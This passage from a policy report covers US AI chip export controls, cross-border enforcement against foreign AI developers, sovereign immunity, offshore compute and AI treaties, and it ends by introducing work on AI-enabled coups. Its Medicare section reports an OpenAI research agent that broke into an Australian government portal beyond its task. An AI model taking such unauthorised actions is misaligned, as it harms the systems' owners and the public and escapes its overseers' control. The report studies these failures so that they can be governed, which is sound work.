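The US government uses export licences to limit what computing power companies based in China can buy, though Congress has set no limit on how much an American developer may use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses these licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, so $1 billion of unlawful sales could cost the seller $2 billion, far more than any penalty in the state laws on frontier developers.

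### When a chip needs a licence

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the use. In October 2022, BIS created categories for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them (Federal Register, 2023). It rates each chip by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does up to 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,832, above the 4,800 at which the strictest controls generally start.

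A supplier needs a licence to send such chips to China. Since October 2023 it has also needed one to send them anywhere else for a restricted company, which is one whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Twenty-two countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them almost any product that US export law covers, and BIS usually starts from a presumption of refusal. BIS can list a company that has not been charged with a crime if there is reasonable cause for concern.

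TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so many of them never enter the United States. US law still covers them under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology or equipment. The version of the rule for advanced chips applies worldwide, and the chips remain covered after a foreign company builds them into servers.

### One chip, from sale to remote user

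Suppose a Malaysian company buys Nvidia H200 chips and installs them in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. A Chinese developer rents them, logs in from Beijing, trains a model and downloads it.

| Step | Licence needed since 19 November 2026? | How control can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to the Malaysian company | Yes | The seller relies partly on what the buyer tells it |
| Resale of the chips to China | Yes | A smuggler will not apply |
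| Rental above 12 million TPP to restricted companies | Yes | The data centre may not know who its customer really is |
| Rental below that level | Usually not | Customers can spread their work over several sites |
| Download of the trained model | Not under the chip rules | The developer can copy the file freely |

Before 19 November, the sale to Malaysia needed no licence in practice unless the chips were for a restricted company. The rental to the customer in Beijing was the contested step. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that view, the rental needed no licence because the customer received no hardware.

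Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) suggests that some of the chips were probably smuggled onwards, but that Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips because they could apparently rent them.

The Biden administration tried to deal with this in January 2025 through its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for allies and small orders. Large approved cloud companies would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and took 18 months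 to replace it.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The replacement is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Commerce issued the rule, but the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it and directing its release.

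A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). In law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The threshold equals 758 H100s or, as National Law Review calculates, five of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks. It also applies to separate sites if their operators link them to share work.

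This is a low threshold for training. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 758 of them would need about 380 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The rule counts the hardware customers can use, not the size of a training run, so it also applies when they run finished models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that training thresholds miss that stage.

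The rule applies to cloud providers as well as chip sellers. If the Malaysian company later starts renting to the Chinese developer above the threshold, BIS treats this as a new "transfer", and the company must get a licence even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies at this level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

To stay within the rule, a foreign provider has to find out:

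- who owns or controls each customer, directly or indirectly, and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters
- how much computing power restricted companies get across all its linked sites
- whether a customer from an unrestricted country is training models for a restricted company or supplying models to it
- whether any customer's use has changed since the chips arrived.

The chip seller must be able to show BIS the results of the provider's customer checks. If the provider won't or can't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. Sellers will therefore put pressure on providers that BIS itself might struggle to inspect.

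A provider does not need a licence for computing power that restricted companies use only to rank or recommend products and content, as long as somebody reports the arrangement to BIS. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content, so a Chinese social media company could use rented chips to choose which videos to show people, but not to make the videos.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips, whatever their use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. American cloud companies can therefore equip their Malaysian data centres without this licence, but the limit on renting to restricted companies still applies to them. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign foundries.

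### Is the rule lawful, and what does it miss?

It is unclear whether BIS has the authority to regulate rentals, because it previously pressed Congress to pass a bill granting that power, the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The government can argue that restricting rentals is still regulating chips, because it has always been able to restrict what buyers do with them. That argument works fairly well for new shipments, since BIS can attach conditions to a sale, but it is strained for chips that somebody lawfully installed two years ago. A challenger would also face a procedural obstacle, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

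BIS also claims that some rentals were already unlawful. The 2023 rule covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now says this always included a Chinese company that used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power. It advises violators to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. They seem weaker than that, because a provider that had read the official advice of 2009 and 2014 could reasonably have thought that renting was legal, and courts are reluctant to punish people who had no fair warning.

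The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have never been exported. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia could rent them in Texas without breaking this rule. A developer might also stay outside the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected foreign sites. It could hardly train one large model that way, since linking the sites would bring them under the rule, but it could use them to answer its customers' questions.

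### Megaspeed and slow enforcement

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which takes the figures from other outlets. The US government suspects Megaspeed of also diverting chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged it by late November.

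Renting chips to Alibaba from a third country may have been lawful at the time, in which case the rules were too weak. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been plainly illegal, so if that happened, a stricter rule would not have helped unless officials enforced it.

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to the company, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list the next month. BIS took another 17 months to act. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

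BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, less than four weeks after the New York Times reported that US officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. China calls the spying accusations groundless. The listings were the Commerce Department's first since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed would have alerted the company in 2025.

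One of the other six is a Singaporean unit of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). Listing companies one at a time encourages their owners to set up new ones. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to extend listings automatically to certain affiliates, but then suspended it until 9 November 2026, with the option to extend the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

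Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, criticised the Megaspeed listing because it lacks "Footnote 4", a label that extends a listing to many more foreign-made products. He argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Commerce replied that other rules already cover advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Commerce is probably right about advanced chips, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains, so the missing label matters mainly for less powerful ones.

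The listing does not take away any chips that Megaspeed already has. Malaysia can do more about chips on its own territory, and NextShark reports that the Malaysian government will tell the country's data centres not to host or serve the seven companies.

### Permission to sell to China

Officials can also approve exports that the rules are meant to control. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse certain chip exports to China and adopted case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

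Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to licensing records that Representative Brian Mast released on 19 November. That is four times the number in SpaceX's Colossus 1. Tencent was approved for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to Lau and colleagues. None of the chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

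The approvals therefore had not given China any computing power by May, and they broke no rule. But they show that the strictness of a licence requirement depends on the officials who apply it. BIS will also review applications under the November rule case by case, so the same department could approve the rentals that the rule was written to stop.

It is also odd to restrict renting more tightly than selling. A provider in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer that misuses its chips, but the US government cannot switch off a chip that Tencent owns in Shenzhen. If the government is willing to let Chinese companies have a given amount of computing power, renting it to them is safer than selling them the chips.

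### Bills and technical checks

Several chip bills are competing for a place in the defence bill that Congress passes nearly every year. Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, support adding chip restrictions to it. Bills left out of it will lapse in early January.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it would do | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Official discretion | Permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and remote access to them | Revised text in circulation |
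| Chip Security Act | Weak enforcement | Require ways to verify where exported chips are | Revised text in circulation |
| Senator Pete Ricketts's bill | Weak enforcement | Force a decision on listing within 30 days | Proposed |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Weak rules | Identify who rents the chips and who owns the customer | Effectively required of foreign data centres by the November rule |
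| Nvidia's location checks | Weak enforcement | Make some overseas cloud providers verify where their chips are | Announced as company policy |

The AI OVERWATCH Act was milder when it was introduced in December 2025. It would have let Congress review and block individual licences, much as it can with large arms sales. That would be better than a permanent ban in one respect, because today's most advanced chip will be ordinary in a few years. But Congress rarely manages to block an arms sale, and a president who wanted to approve a licence could veto its objection.

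Location verification can work by timing a signal. A server in Singapore sends a message that only the chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, because network congestion can also cause a delay. The method also depends on the chip's cryptographic key staying secret, or a computer in Singapore could answer in its place.

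Location checks would help against smuggling but not against unlawful rentals. Catching those requires checking the customers. If Megaspeed had kept every chip in Malaysia and rented them all to Alibaba, the chips would have passed every location check.

Customer checks are easiest when a few large companies rent thousands of chips for months. Ansari notes that the checks are much harder when a provider receives huge numbers of small automated requests to run a model. He also finds that none of the 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement methods he rates is adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. A Chinese company using a chain of shell companies might also get past an ordinary provider's checks, although a request for 10,000 chips from an unknown start-up should make any provider suspicious.

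### Costs, privacy and foreign suppliers

Holland & Knight expect the November rule to create a significant compliance burden throughout the supply chain. The burden will be heaviest for smaller providers, which have fewer lawyers to trace a customer's ownership through several countries. A provider whose local law forbids it to disclose customer information could lose its supply of chips even if it serves no restricted company, because BIS treats the inability to provide that information as a warning sign.

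How strong the privacy objection is depends on what the provider has to look at. Banks already check who owns their corporate customers, and asking cloud companies to do the same for very large rentals seems reasonable. Finding out whether a Singaporean customer is training a model on behalf of a Chinese one is more intrusive, because ownership records will not show that. The provider can ask for a written assurance, but it might have to inspect the customer's work to verify it. A sensible rule would require inspection only when there are specific grounds for suspicion.

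The controls also cost American companies sales. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, the 880,000 approved chips would bring in $22 billion, some of which chip companies could spend on research. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei and other local suppliers. A foreign provider that finds the November rule too troublesome could buy Chinese chips instead, and American officials would then learn nothing about its customers.

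This objection to a permanent ban is serious but weaker than it sounds. China has strong reasons to build its own chip industry whatever the United States sells it, and a Chinese developer that gets H200s can train better models now. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends largely on how soon Chinese factories can make comparable chips in large numbers. If that is many years away, the controls provide a useful delay, but if it is two years away, Nvidia may lose a market for little benefit.

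### What an approved user may do

Export controls determine who gets computing power but place few limits on what an approved user does with it. The conditions on sales to China in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments at half the volume of the product sold for use in the United States, require an outside laboratory to review each shipment, and require the buyer to run checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. Other rules prohibit military uses. But if the chips had shipped, Tencent could have trained a model on them without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons, and without telling anyone if the model escaped.

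American companies have even fewer conditions to meet. The monthly reports on chips sent to the five countries cover the parties, the product, its performance and the quantity (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), but not what the chips are used to train. If the hypothetical developer rented its data centre in Malaysia, the supplier might need a licence because the provider is foreign, unless the developer counts as the "end user". Once the chips were running, the export rules would not require the developer to follow a safety framework, secure its model weights or report an incident.

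BIS could attach such duties to an export licence. It already makes Chinese buyers screen remote users, so its conditions can govern conduct long after delivery. A requirement to protect weights from theft would also fit its national security purpose well. However, the duties would apply only to chips that leave the United States, so a developer could avoid them by training its model inside the country.

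## Foreign controllers: jurisdiction, immunity and enforcement

When a controller is in another country, a state can often pass a law against its conduct and even win a judgment, yet be unable to make it pay or stop. International lawyers therefore divide jurisdiction, a state's legal authority, into three powers:

- Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules. A state may regulate conduct on its territory, what its nationals do anywhere and, more controversially, foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home.
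- Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power of a state's courts to try a defendant, usually because the defendant does business there or caused harm there.
- Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel, by seizing money, arresting people or switching off machines.

A state's power to enforce its law almost always stops at its border. In the *Lotus* case (1927), about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" without permission.

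Suppose the hypothetical developer sells $200 million of subscriptions a year in a country where it has no office, staff or bank account. The country requires AI companies to report escaped agents, the developer fails to report one, and a local court fines it $50 million. The country has validly used its first two powers, but the developer's money is in the United States. American courts won't collect the fine. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another".

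A local bank that lost money to the same agent would do better. Most American states enforce foreign judgments for compensation if the foreign court was fair and had proper authority over the defendant. Their statutes cover only money judgments, so an order to retrain the model would be much harder to enforce.

The country can still block the developer's website and stop local banks from paying it. A developer that earns $200 million a year there might well pay $50 million to stay, but one that earns $5 million would probably leave.

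By contrast, the country that hosts the developer's data centre can quickly send police to seal the building, but the developer may not have broken any of that country's laws. The developer can also copy its model's weights to another country before the police arrive.

### How the EU AI Act reaches abroad

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, in the text published by the legal archive ETO, covers foreign companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market and those whose AI systems produce output used in the Union. A Canadian firm that uses AI to screen job applications for a Paris employer would therefore have to comply.

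A model provider based outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative established in the EU, according to RGPD's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, and keeps a copy for ten years, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*. Friedl (2025) points out that EU laws on personal data, online platforms and medical devices use the same arrangement to give Europeans someone they can contact.

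The representative does not have to cover the provider's unpaid fines. The EU's Digital Services Act expressly lets authorities hold a platform's representative liable, but the AI Act has no such clause for the representatives of model providers. Copying that clause would be a simple improvement. Representatives would then charge more, and might refuse a developer whose safety practices worried them.

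Only the European Commission can enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, although national authorities can ask it to act. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) expects the Commission to start with informal talks and use its formal powers if those fail. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

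"A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. That is true of a lab with a large European business, because national courts can collect a Commission fine from its assets anywhere in the Union, including money that European customers owe it. The hypothetical developer's European sales of $5 billion a year would cover the maximum fine in about 44 days.

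A provider that gives its model away and has no assets or operations in Europe can ignore the fine. The Commission can request the model's withdrawal under *Article 93* of the AI Act, but that request goes to the same provider. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not expressly let the Commission order an internet company to block a model. EU product-safety law lets national authorities order blocking as a last resort against a serious risk, and this power might cover an app built on the model. Where it does not apply, the Commission would depend on app stores and cloud companies choosing to help.

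### Clearview AI and DeepSeek

No foreign developer has yet fought an AI Act fine, so the best evidence comes from data-protection law. Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs from the internet into a face-recognition database and sells searches of it, mainly to police forces. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed penalties totalling about €96 million, including €5.2 million that France added because Clearview had disobeyed its first order. Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. According to noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, the company ignored the EU authorities.

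Clearview contested a British fine of £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because the company's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities British data law does not cover. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision, holding that a private company does not escape the law by selling to foreign states, and sent the case back for a decision on the rest of the appeal. The ruling came more than three years after the regulator imposed the fine, and settled only that it had the authority to do so.

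American claimants got much further. In 2022 Clearview settled with the American Civil Liberties Union, agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved another settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million. These claimants were suing a company in its own country, where a court could enforce the result.

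European authorities are now considering action against Clearview's executives. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was examining whether it could hold the directors personally liable, and noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025. A criminal case may be harder for executives in New York to ignore than a fine, because they could risk arrest if they travelled to Austria.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also denied that European law applied to it. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy. On 30 January the authority ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing Italians' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, though people could reportedly still use the website.

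Italy's competition authority asked DeepSeek for less, and DeepSeek complied. The authority opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not clearly warn users that its chatbot can invent facts. DeepSeek offered better warnings, and by early January 2026 the authority had made the offer binding and closed the case. DeepSeek had a reason to cooperate because it wanted Italian users, whereas Clearview had already copied the photographs it needed and wanted nothing more from Europe.

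### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 the foreign controller was OpenAI, an American company. It had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research Australian medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises almost 100 pages of government emails and messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. According to these records, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute early on 19 June, Australian time. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system.

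OpenAI later told the government that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

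| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
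| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after it knew of the breach. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that this was a mistake. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and an Australian committee cannot compel a witness who stays in California.

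Government officials were slow too, taking nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. The responsible minister was briefed that the breach had no regulatory implications. The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publicise the incident unless both sides consented.

Ministers considered referring the matter to the police and asked whether Australian law was fit for purpose, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. As the victim, the government could have made that report.

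A prosecution would have been difficult anyway. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data covers foreign conduct with results in Australia, so it reaches OpenAI. But the prosecutor must prove intent, as under American hacking law, and OpenAI's staff had only asked the agent to do research. Australia had ways to enforce a penalty, since OpenAI had a team and customers there, but it had no offence that fitted the conduct and no duty to report. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at the company's discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

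On 10 November Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, though he did not publish its findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will face no criminal penalty. The government plans a bill in 2027 and a regulator that can punish developers for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent tests of their models. The recommendations are more tentative, asking the government to "consider" mandatory reporting and to explore legal protection for companies that disclose near misses.

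OpenAI knew by 12 August, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would have brought the report about 26 days earlier. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when apparently nobody at OpenAI had noticed. The law would also need to require developers to monitor their agents, and it would need to name an office that must receive reports at any hour.

Another recommendation is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Tech Policy Press's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes a comparable corporate offence based on British and American law.

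The offence would avoid the problem of intent, and a company that had taken reasonable steps would have a defence. The offence would be much less effective against a developer with no presence in Australia. An American court would not enforce the fine, and Australia could not normally extradite an executive from the United States unless the conduct was also a serious crime there.

### When the controller is a state

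A foreign government, or a company it owns, can also claim sovereign immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not try another state. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 makes foreign states immune from civil suits unless an exception applies. The most important exception covers commercial activity that is carried on in the United States or has a direct effect there.

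US courts decide whether a foreign state's activity is commercial by looking at what the state did rather than its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), Argentina postponed payments on its government bonds during a financial crisis. The Supreme Court let the bondholders sue because private companies also issue bonds and the payments were due in New York. By the same reasoning, renting out chips is commercial even if a government does it to build a national AI industry.

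| Conduct | Likely result in an American court |
|---|---|
| A state-owned data centre abroad cancels the hypothetical developer's contract and keeps a deposit it had to repay in New York | The developer can sue |
| A state-owned developer sells subscriptions to Americans, and its model injures one | The victim can sue |
| A foreign spy agency uses AI agents to break into an American hospital from abroad | The agency is probably immune |
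| A foreign ministry uses the hypothetical developer's model to refuse visas | The ministry is immune, but the developer is not |

The result for the spy agency follows from *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017). An American living in Maryland said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. The D.C. Circuit dismissed his case because the exception for wrongful injuries requires the whole wrong to occur in the United States, and Ethiopia had planned and directed the spying from abroad.

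An accident is a harder case. Suppose a foreign state-owned laboratory tests an agent, as OpenAI did, and the agent breaks into an American company. Private companies test agents too, so the victim could argue that the test was a commercial activity with a direct effect in the United States. The state would answer that hacking is not commerce. The victim's argument seems stronger if the laboratory is developing a product for sale, and much weaker if the army is developing a weapon.

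Immunity also depends on who owns the company. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a company counts as state-owned only if the state itself holds a majority of the shares, so a subsidiary of a state-owned company does not qualify on that basis. Humain, the Saudi AI company, belongs mainly to the Public Investment Fund, so to claim immunity it would probably have to show that it is an "organ" of the Saudi state. A private contractor is even less likely to get immunity. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit refused it to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company that said it was acting for governments when its software attacked WhatsApp users.

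Even a claimant who wins may not get paid, because a state's property has its own immunity, separate from the state's immunity from suit. An American court can usually take the US assets of a state-owned company that does business in the country. If the defendant is the state itself, the court can generally take only property used for the commercial activity behind the claim, and cannot take an embassy, military equipment or a data centre abroad. A developer that rents chips from a state-owned provider should therefore insist on a written waiver of immunity and on arbitration, since courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitration awards under the 1958 New York Convention.

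### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copies spread faster than courts can act. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, and anyone can copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

Italy's privacy order against DeepSeek shows the limit of enforcing orders against a foreign controller. DeepSeek publishes its main models, so an Italian company can download one and run it in Milan. The privacy objection mostly disappears for that copy, because it sends nothing to China. An order based on a dangerous capability, such as help with a biological weapon, would be just as urgent for the copy in Milan as for DeepSeek's own service, but much harder to enforce.

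Regulators can act against the people and companies still within their reach. Italy can regulate the company in Milan as a user of AI, and cloud providers and model-sharing sites can remove copies. Someone who substantially changes a published model can become its provider under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines suggest this happens when the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so someone who makes a model dangerous this way may escape the provider's duties.

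The AI Act exempts foreign providers of free and open-source models from appointing an authorised representative unless the model presents a systemic risk. This makes sense for a small university model, but it leaves Europeans without a contact if the model later proves dangerous.

### Ships and satellites

A data centre at sea is usually still subject to national law, but which state's law applies depends partly on where it is. A coastal state's law applies in full within 12 nautical miles of its coast. The state also controls fixed installations built for economic purposes out to 200 nautical miles. On the high seas, a ship is generally subject only to the state whose flag it flies, and an owner can choose a flag state that has no AI laws.

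In 2000, HavenCo similarly put servers on a wartime fort off the English coast, which its owners call the independent country of Sealand, and promised customers freedom from most laws. Britain did not recognise Sealand and had already extended its territorial waters past the fort in 1987, but it never needed to raid the fort. HavenCo attracted few customers and closed in 2008.

A training cluster would depend on land even more than HavenCo's web servers did. It would need hundreds of megawatts, replacement chips and engineers, all of which normally come through a country's port. American export controls would still cover its chips, and the United States could regulate an American owner as its national. The hypothetical developer would therefore gain little by moving its training to sea. A developer with friendly ports and no American owners or chips would be a more serious problem, but it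 would hardly need a ship because it could build in the friendly country.

A company needs more permissions to compute in orbit than in Texas. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and each state must authorise and continually supervise its companies' activities in space. An American company needs a launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration and a radio licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In January 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres.

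None of these licences covers what the chips compute, but Congress could add conditions on AI to them more easily than it could create a licensing system for chips on the ground. Other governments would find it harder to enforce their own rules. If an American satellite served an illegal model to Europeans, the European Commission could ask ground stations in Europe to stop carrying its signals, but it could not inspect or seize the satellite.

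### Treaties and talks

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention requires governments to ensure their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers private companies fully when they act for public authorities. For all other private activity, each state chooses between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice.

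The choice made it easier for countries with different legal systems, including the United States, to sign. A state that chooses other measures must still address the risks, but the wording is loose enough for it to rely largely on voluntary standards. The convention also leaves out national defence, lets states exempt national security, and excludes research on unreleased systems unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy. Testing an agent on the open internet arguably meets that condition, so the convention could apply to an incident like the one in Australia.

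The convention would not, however, give the Australian government a claim against OpenAI, because it binds only the states that ratify it. Those states report to one another and discuss problems at a conference, but the convention has no court that can issue orders. Its best use is probably to press governments to pass laws that national courts can enforce.

The United States and China have agreed on much less. After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. The only comparable agreement came in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither arrangement binds companies or lets one country inspect the other's laboratories.

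The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American AI agent hacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and explaining the mistake by email to a public inbox would be dangerous. But the White House can pass on only what it knows, so the channel would work much better if American developers had to report such incidents within hours.

An older treaty, the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, does more to help with enforcement. Its parties, which include Australia, the United States and most of Europe but not China, must criminalise intentional break-ins, preserve evidence for one another and extradite suspects. Australian police could use it to request OpenAI's logs through the US Justice Department. Like the national laws, the convention does not cover unintended break-ins. If the parties added an offence of failing to prevent them,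 it would also be easier to extradite the people responsible.

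## When AI systems carry out the orders

Courts and regulators rely on people to carry out their orders, and so do leaders who want to break the law. Those people sometimes refuse, stall, report the order or testify about it afterwards. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers and police officers stalled, and enough legislators got into the building to vote the decree down within hours. An army commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote partly to the troops' half-hearted conduct.

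Employees can restrain company executives in the same way. Erika Cheung, a laboratory worker at the blood-testing company Theranos, told a federal regulator in 2015 that the company's tests were unreliable, and testified at the trial of its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, in 2021. An AI system doing Cheung's job might have processed the samples without reporting the problem to anyone.

### Would AI remove this restraint?

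Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that very capable AI could let one person or a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Most of their reasoning also applies to lesser abuses by a head of government or a chief executive.

The argument starts from the claim that nobody can abuse power on a large scale alone. This is nearly certain for countries, since no president can hold one without soldiers and officials, but the claim is weaker for companies, where a few engineers can change a model that millions of people use.

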